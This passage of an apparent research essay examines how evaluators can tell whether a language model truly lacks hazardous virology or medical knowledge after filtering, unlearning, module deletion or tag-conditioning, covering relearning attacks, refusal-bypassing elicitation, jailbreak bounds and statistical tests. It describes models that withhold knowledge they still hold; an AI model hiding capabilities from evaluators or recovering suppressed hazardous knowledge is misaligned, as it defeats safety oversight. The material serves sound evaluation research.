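Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, makes the measure harder to interpret. They first remove the documents that are most medical from the pretraining corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they take one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes those documents less probable under the model. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

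They compared DETER with ordinary document filtering, with token filtering, and with RMU applied to a filtered model. For models with 1.03 billion parameters, the results were:

| Model | Rise in medical task loss before fine-tuning | PubMed tokens needed | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Token-filtered | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
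| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had the highest loss on correct medical answers of the four models, which suggested that it retained the least medical knowledge. During fine-tuning, it reached the target nearly fourteen times faster than the DETER model. An evaluator who ranked the safeguards by initial loss would have rated RMU above DETER, even though RMU was more fragile.

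The DETER model may have relearned more slowly because it started further from the target loss on PubMed text. Its starting loss was 8.04 above the baseline, compared with 4.05 for RMU. But another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows that a higher starting loss doesn't necessarily slow relearning. An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients. The experiment compared sharing these averages between the ordinary steps and the suppression steps with keeping them separate. With 224-million-parameter models, sharing raised the initial PubMed loss by 25.23 and separation by only 8.11, yet the model with shared averages relearned faster (a ratio of 2.47, compared with 3.35). Nearly all of its additional loss disappeared in the first few steps.

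DETER also shows why slow relearning is poor evidence of ignorance. The filtered model never trained on the removed documents. The DETER model trained repeatedly on some of them, although only to make them less probable, and it needed twenty times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model to reach the target. Something other than missing knowledge must be slowing it down, because otherwise it would have to be far more ignorant than a model with no exposure to those documents.

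The timing of suppression matters too. In a 521-million-parameter model, Glarou and Jaggi raised the ratio from 13.5 to 16.0 by starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, without changing the number of suppression steps. They leave open whether their safeguards differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how the model organises what it knows.

These results don't establish that a model with medical knowledge can relearn slowly, because the ordinary part of DETER's pretraining used filtered text. Glarou and Jaggi came closer in a smaller experiment, where they applied the suppression to a 113-million-parameter model that also trained normally on the medical documents. The suppression again increased the amount of fine-tuning the model needed to match the baseline. They suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both kinds of training, and so retain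 the knowledge despite the suppression. If they are right, a developer could produce a model that holds the knowledge but still does well on a test of tamper resistance.

O'Brien and colleagues' results with false biology documents weakly support the same conclusion. Training on these documents seemed to make models slightly slower to learn the real material afterwards. But it also often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests, so they can't have learned more slowly simply because they knew less.

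### Relearning the style before the facts

In the DETER results, the model trained with ordinary filtering caught up with the baseline after 0.10 million tokens, which took only two or three training steps. This may be the most surprising number in the results. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had still not caught up after 305 million tokens.

The results probably differ mainly because the two experiments measured different things, though they also used different subjects and model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical articles. Glarou and Jaggi's models had all trained on educational web pages, so research articles were somewhat unfamiliar even to the baseline. A few training steps on PubMed can teach a filtered model how such articles are written. This improvement can make up for its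 missing medical knowledge, while the baseline gets no such training.

The task losses support this explanation. As mentioned earlier, the filtered 521-million-parameter model still did badly on medical questions when it first matched the baseline on PubMed, and so did the others. All the losses are relative to the baseline's:

| Model | PubMed tokens needed | Medical task loss before | Medical task loss at the target |
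|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token-filtered | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

Fast relearning measured in this way therefore doesn't show that a model had the knowledge before, or even that it has the knowledge now.

In the RMU row, the model's task loss fell from 5.35 above the baseline to 1.63 above it in about four steps, almost level with the filtered model. This model had been pretrained on filtered text, so the fine-tuning seems to have removed the suppression and revealed that the model lacked the knowledge. If RMU had been applied to an unfiltered model, the loss would presumably have fallen much closer to the baseline. An evaluator who wants to know what a model holds may learn more from the level at which its loss settles after a little training than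 from the time it takes to match a baseline on ordinary text.

RMU also delays recovery. Applying it to the filtered model raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by about 40% at this size and 47% at the largest. The suppression might therefore partly offset a large reduction in fine-tuning that an unlearned model gets from already knowing the material. This may be one reason why the RMU model in Rathi and Radford's experiment needed only a third less fine-tuning than the document-filtered model. A fairer comparison would apply the same suppression to the filtered model before fine-tuning either one.

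### Deleting the weights that learned

Tagging uses labels on the training text to change what a model does when the tag is present. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use such labels to control which weights learn from the text. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each flagged subject to every feed-forward layer of the network, next to a much larger core. For an input h, the layer's output is:

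output = core(h) + m_1 × module_1(h) + … + m_n × module_n(h)

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help predict the next token. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment with realistic data). Virology knowledge therefore tends to collect in the module, which the developer can later delete.

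Roland and colleagues tested this with 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They deleted modules, then fine-tuned the model on 512 sequences from each missing subject, about half a million tokens. They fixed this budget and measured how much of the baseline's performance the model reached. They expressed the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that the baseline needed to reach the same loss, so a ratio of 1 means full recovery.

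The models with deleted modules behaved much like filtered models, both before and after fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. MaxEnt lowered performance at first, but fine-tuning on the same half-million tokens brought performance back to near the baseline.

This is better evidence for the relearning argument than the Deep Ignorance attack, because GRAM separates exposure to the text from storage of what was learned. The GRAM model trained on the flagged text but no longer had the weights that learned most from it, and it relearned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the text. Unlearning changed the MaxEnt model's weights but didn't remove any, and that model recovered quickly.

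A tag leaves all the weights in place too, so it is more like switching off a GRAM module than deleting it. Gradually raising a module's m from 0 to 1 restores the missing ability to the baseline's level, much as supplying the tag can restore a tag-conditioned model's answers. It is therefore reasonable to expect a tag-conditioned model to recover more like MaxEnt than like GRAM, but these experiments don't test this.

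They also share DETER's main weakness, which is that the evaluations measure only text prediction, not performance on real tasks. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, acknowledges this.

Roland and colleagues also found that, between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, larger models were harder to restore. Part of this trend follows from the design of the test. Larger models were trained on more data, but the fine-tuning budget stayed the same, so it was a smaller fraction of what the baseline had received.

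### Other reasons for a difference in speed

Even with a good measure, two models can relearn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to the knowledge they hold about the flagged subject. One is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate that brought each model to the target soonest. At 1.03 billion parameters, the best rate for the RMU model was twice that for the filtered model. They also found that fine-tuning was slower when the attacker's optimizer differed from the one used in pretraining. If an evaluator uses the same settings for every model, one may appear to lack the knowledge only because the settings suit it badly.

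The size of a training step also limits what the test can detect. Each of Glarou and Jaggi's steps used 40,960 tokens, so their filtered model needed only two or three steps to reach the target. A model that needed a third as many tokens and one that needed a tenth as many would both reach it in the first step. Smaller steps, or a target that takes longer to reach, would distinguish the two.

Related knowledge can speed up learning as well. A model that knows cell biology will probably learn virology faster than one that doesn't. A loss of related knowledge doesn't seem to explain why DETER relearns so slowly, because at the largest size it did less damage to biology than RMU did (task loss rose by 0.59, compared with 1.13). But the effect of related knowledge is a serious problem for testing a tag-conditioned model. Flagged virology papers contain a lot of ordinary vocabulary, background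 and laboratory method along with the hazardous details. A model trained on them might learn the next virology paper quickly because it knows the field, even if it has retained none of the hazardous details.

Errors in the filter can push the result in either direction. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data and treated the unlabelled text as general text when they filtered. The resulting models reached an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, before any fine-tuning on those subjects. A filtered model like this would have little left to relearn, so a tag-conditioned model could hold all the knowledge and still show hardly any advantage over it. (GRAM did better with the same missing labels, at 0.60. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns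 from unlabelled text on that subject.)

A very strict filter causes the opposite error. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. The filtered model may learn medicine more slowly because it wasn't trained on those non-medical documents, and a model that was trained on them would then seem to have known more medicine than it did.

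### What a test of a tag-conditioned model would have to show

A convincing test would start with a tag-conditioned model and a filtered model that had received the same refusal training, so that overcoming refusals would take about as long for both. The evaluator would fine-tune both models on flagged material without the tag, using the best learning rate for each, and score their answers to questions at frequent intervals. How well each model predicts ordinary text could serve as a secondary measure.

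The test would also need to separate remembering from learning quickly. One way is to teach both models some invented facts about fictional viruses, written in the same style as the flagged material. Neither model can have stored these facts, so any difference in speed must come from background knowledge, format or the training settings. The evaluator can then calculate:

memory advantage = (F_flagged ÷ T_flagged) ÷ (F_new ÷ T_new)

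Here F and T are the number of passes through the material that the filtered and tag-conditioned models need before they answer a fixed share of questions correctly. Suppose the filtered model needs eight passes for both the flagged facts and the invented ones, while the tag-conditioned model needs two for the flagged facts and six for the invented ones. The tag-conditioned model is then four times as fast as the filtered model on the flagged facts and 1.33 times as fast on the invented ones, so its memory advantage is 4 ÷ 1.33, or 3. That would be good evidence that it had stored some of the flagged facts, if the invented facts were about as hard to learn as the flagged ones.

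The evaluator could strengthen the case by keeping some flagged facts out of the fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger did, and checking whether only the tag-conditioned model recovers them.

A memory advantage of about 1 would be much harder to interpret. The model might never have stored the facts, or its training might have made them slow to recover, just as DETER's suppression seems to slow new learning. Token Inoculation includes no such suppression, but it trains the model to refuse questions without the tag that it answers with the tag. Nobody has established how this training affects relearning.

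None of these studies tests relearning in a tag-conditioned model. Lee and colleagues say that a published model would need additional defences that act on the weights. Their Qwen model would probably relearn quickly, because it already held much of the knowledge and, by their account, the marking stage neither added nor removed any. A more informative test would use a model trained on the flagged facts only in tagged text. Its relearning speed could help show whether it had stored those facts, even if they never appeared in its untagged answers.

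## Which tests should be run, and how can they be checked first?

Nobody has run these tests on a tag-conditioned model and a matched filtered model side by side, so their error rates are unknown. An evaluator can measure those rates by first running each test on models built to have or lack certain facts.

### OpenUnlearning's check

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran such a check on 12 measures of whether a model has forgotten something. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. They trained 60 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Thirty learned the 400 target answers, some in reworded form or as biographies. The other thirty didn't, and some of them trained on false answers or celebrity biographies instead. They also varied the learning rate and the length of training,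 so that a measure couldn't succeed by detecting incidental differences in how the models were trained.

They call a measure faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the facts than to models that don't. They quantify this with AUC, the share of pairs in which a model with the facts outscores a model without them. Suppose three models with the facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without them score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the facts scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and a useless one about 0.5.

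Dorna and colleagues then tested robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models. For each measure, they kept only the models that counted as unlearned by that measure and retained at least 80% of their general usefulness. They then either stored these models' weights less precisely, in 4 bits each (quantization), or trained the models for one pass on the target facts.

- Quantization robustness = score before ÷ score after
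- Relearning robustness = gain of a model that never had the facts ÷ gain of the unlearned model

Both have a maximum of 1. Quantization can't add knowledge to a model, so if a score rises afterwards, the measure probably missed some knowledge before. The paper's text swaps the labels "before" and "after", but then a rise would count in the measure's favour. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it stays low if either is low.

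| Measure | What it records | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | Share of answer tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
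| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | Whether the model's confidence suggests it trained on the text | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
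| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap when the prompt presses for an answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | As for ZLib | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | As for ZLib | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | As for ZLib | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Small gaps in this ranking mean little. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of about 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 by a common approximation, so we can barely distinguish 0.92 from 0.95. The ranking also doesn't include accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, so we can't use it to judge how far to trust a WMDP score.

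The results also depend on the set-up. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied a similar check to 20 measures and found relearning robustness of only 0.06 to 0.20 for word-overlap measures, well below the values in the table. The paper's own measure scored highest overall, at 0.951. It uses activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations and observing the effect. The result is promising, but it would be more convincing if it came from researchers who hadn't designed the measure. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the approach to models that process images as well as text.

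### The missing pool

The faithfulness check used 60 models, and every model that had the facts had also learned to state them. A high AUC therefore shows that a measure can distinguish models that have and state the facts from models that lack them, but not that it can detect knowledge a model withholds.

Suppose a measure has an AUC of 0.95 on these pools but can't distinguish tag-conditioned models from filtered ones. If tag-conditioned models made up half of the pool of models with the facts, the AUC would fall to the average of 0.95 and 0.50, or about 0.73. If they made up the whole pool, it would be 0.50. It could also fall below 0.50, because refusals can push a tag-conditioned model's exam score below a filtered model's.

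The robustness check partly makes up for this, because some of its unlearned models were trained to say "I don't know". But nobody knew in advance how much each model had retained, and there is no obvious reason why quantization would undo a tag.

A better check would use invented facts again, with five kinds of model:

- models trained on the facts with no tag
- models never trained on the facts, some of which have learned to refuse questions about the subject
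- models trained on the facts only in tagged text, with and without refusal training
- models that learned the facts openly and received the tag later, as in Token Inoculation
- models that learned to respond to the tag on harmless text but never saw the facts

Some of the ignorant models refuse, so that a test cannot succeed just by detecting refusals. Ignorant models with a tag would expose a test that reacts to the tag itself. Before counting a tag-conditioned model as one that has the facts, the evaluator should supply the tag and confirm that the model answers. The evaluator should also compute a separate AUC for each kind of tag-conditioned model, since an average could hide a complete failure on one kind.

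This would take little compute. Dorna and colleagues report that experiments with their one-billion-parameter model take 15 minutes, so 100 such models might take about a day on one processor. The main weakness is that the models would learn the facts through brief fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. A test that fails on these models isn't worth using, but one that works on them could still fail on a model that learned its virology in pretraining.

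The evaluator should also compare two samples from the same model. They should show no difference, so any difference the test reports is a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a procedure by Kaplan that includes this check, called a null test.

### How small a difference can an exam detect?

A test that passes these checks can still give a misleading result by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating an exam's questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a score s on n questions is then √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n), which extends the earlier formula for a guessing model to any score. For a model scoring 25% on the 868 WMDP-Bio Robust questions, this is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. The difference between two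 such models' scores has a standard error of 2.1 points. The observed difference must exceed about 4 points to be statistically significant, and the true difference must be nearly 6 points for the exam to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Comparing the models question by question can reduce the error, because models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, a difference of about 3 points would be significant. Two models that are mostly guessing may have a much lower correlation, though, so this method will probably help least when scores are near chance.

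The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Some WMDP questions rely on the same information, so they aren't independent. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading exam with several questions per passage. The formula also covers only one set of weights. Another training run might produce quite a different model, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

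These errors matter most when an evaluator wants to report that two models score the same. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' strongly and weakly filtered models scored 34.68% and 33.87% on the Robust questions, which is not a significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference, calculated without pairing, runs from about −3 to +5 points, so the strongly filtered model could be several points better.

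To show that two scores are close, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter before looking at the data, then testing whether the results rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can show that the difference is exactly zero.

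With 868 unpaired questions, even identical scores near chance would rule out only differences larger than about 3.4 points. For an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equal, the margin must be about 6 points. After correcting for guessing, a 6-point difference corresponds to knowing 8% of the answers, or about 70 facts. A margin of 2 points would require roughly 8,000 questions, more than six times as many as WMDP-Bio has.

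Choosing the margin is also difficult, because nobody has established how many virology facts make a model noticeably more dangerous. By contrast, clinicians can use a margin of 9 millimetres for back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better after a change of that size.

### Matching the test to the claim

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on what the developer is claiming.

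If the claim is that users of a closed service can't get hazardous answers from the model, the right test is to question it without the tag, as a determined user would, because the claim is about behaviour. Hidden knowledge does no harm here if users can't reach it. Lee and colleagues designed Token Inoculation for this situation, in which the provider controls the tokenizer and the serving software, and an attacker sees only the output tokens and their logits.

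If a service returns logits or probabilities, its evaluation should include cloze scoring and forced choice, which can get past refusals. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, the evaluation should also include retraining.

The evaluation should also test the model with jailbreaks, rewordings and worked examples. Lee and colleagues tried typing the tag into the question but don't report how often jailbreaks succeeded. When n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n, so 300 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1%. That limit applies only to attempts like the ones in the test, and a more skilful attacker might succeed more often.

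Other developers claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, or want to publish its weights. For them, behaviour without the tag is the wrong measure, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights can insert the tag or retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer could use such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Slow relearning supports the claim that restoring the knowledge would take a lot of training, but DETER's results show that it is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

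A model that really lacks the withheld knowledge may still be able to help someone with the subject. None of O'Brien and colleagues' models, including those trained on filtered data, withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer. Claims about whether a model can help therefore need tests in which it has access to documents.

### What each kind of model should do

The table gives the expected result of each test. M marks a result that researchers have measured on that kind of model, and P marks a prediction from related evidence.

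| Test | Filtered | Tag-conditioned | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no tag | Somewhat above chance (M) | Low, sometimes below chance (M) | Near chance or somewhat above (M) |
| Multiple choice, with tag | Unchanged (P) | Close to an unrestricted model (M) | Unchanged (P) |
| Written answers, no tag | Mostly wrong (M) | Mostly refusals (M) | Mostly wrong (M) |
| Cloze scoring, no tag | About chance (M) | Above chance if the model only learned to refuse (P) | At or slightly above chance (M) |
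| Probe for right answers, no tag | Low (P) | High (P) | Depends on the method (M) |
| Training on unrelated text | No gain (M) | Uncertain (P) | Large gain after circuit breaking (M) |
| Retraining on some facts, testing others | Little gain (M) | Large gain (P) | Large gain (M) |
| Relearning from flagged text | Slow (M) | Fast (P) | Usually fast (M) |

Some of the measured results come from outside hazardous biology. The results on filtered models' written answers come from medicine, and the results on retraining those models on some facts come from invented birth years.

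The tag-conditioned column is the least certain because all its measured results come from Lee and colleagues' models, which had learned the biology before their training included any tags. If a model learned the facts only from tagged text and had no refusal training, supplying the tag and retraining the model might be the only tests in the table likely to expose the knowledge.

### An invented case

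Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and claims that the model holds no knowledge of hazardous virology. The developer's records show that a classifier flagged the relevant papers, but not whether anyone removed them. The evaluator has a matched filtered model and an unfiltered baseline, and has chosen in advance an equivalence margin of 5 points.

On the 868 Robust questions, the model scores 33%, the filtered model 34% and the baseline 60%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the model and the filtered model, −4.7 to +2.7 points, lies inside the margin, so the two scores are equivalent. The model refuses only 1% of the questions, and its cloze score is at chance. An evaluator who ran only these tests would probably accept the developer's claim.

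The evaluator then divides the questions in half, keeping related ones together. After retraining on one half, the model scores 52% on the other, compared with 36% for the filtered model and 61% for the baseline after the same procedure. The model's lead over the filtered model is 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 23. The recovered share is (52 − 36) ÷ (61 − 36), or 64%.

The filtered model was retrained on the same questions, so those questions can't explain the gap. The tested model must have already held many of the facts, and the developer's claim is false. The model could still be either tag-conditioned or unlearned, because both kinds can give wrong answers and then recover with retraining. When the evaluator asks about tags, the developer finds one in the training code. The model scores 58% with the tag, close to the baseline, which identifies it as tag-conditioned.

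The developer shouldn't publish the weights based on this claim, but a closed service might still be acceptable. If 300 varied attempts to get hazardous answers without the tag all fail, the evaluator can report that attempts of that kind succeed at most about 1% of the time.

### What a report should state

A reader can't interpret a hazard score without knowing the tag condition, the refusal rate, the chance level, the elicitation budget and how a filtered model did on the same test. For the invented case, a few sentences would cover all five:

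> Without the tag, the model answered 33% of 868 four-option questions correctly (standard error 1.6 points) and refused 1%. Guessing would give 25%, and a matched filtered model scored 34%. With the tag directly before the answer, the model scored 58%. After six training passes through 434 of the questions, at the best of three learning rates, it scored 52% on the other 434, and the filtered model scored 36%.

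The evaluator should report the tag's position, since it affects the result. If the exam contains clues, the evaluator should report the model's accuracy from the answer options alone as well as the chance level. If they tried several settings, they should report how many, and which questions they used to choose between them.

Data can cost more than computing time, although researchers usually describe an elicitation budget in training steps or computing time. O'Brien and colleagues note that making the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000, and they suggest that good training data may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing power. An evaluator who uses a ready-made collection of flagged papers should say so, because an attacker might have to build one.

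The filtered model is usually the most expensive item, since it means repeating a whole pretraining run. Several cheaper substitutes are available, though none is as good:

- A smaller matched pair. The developer trains small filtered and tag-conditioned models on the same data as the full-sized model. This is probably the best substitute, but the results may not carry over to a larger model.
- The public Deep Ignorance models. These cost nothing to train and are useful for checking questions and procedures. They are a poor baseline for a stronger model, which could work out more answers from general biology.
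- New or invented facts. The evaluator asks the model under test about findings published after its training data ends, or retrains it on invented ones. Its results show how well it can guess, infer or learn facts it has never seen. The model serves as its own control, but the new facts may be easier or harder than the flagged ones.
- The guessing rate. This costs nothing, but it is too low a baseline, because filtered models can score well above it.

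An unlearned model is not a good substitute for one that never saw the facts. Dorna and colleagues calculated a combined forgetting score, where a higher score means less sign of the facts. A model that had never seen the facts scored 0.31, while one unlearned with GradDiff, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text, scored 0.97. GradDiff ranked first of eight unlearning methods on forgetting and general usefulness, but last when the ranking also counted how closely each model resembled the one that had never seen the facts.
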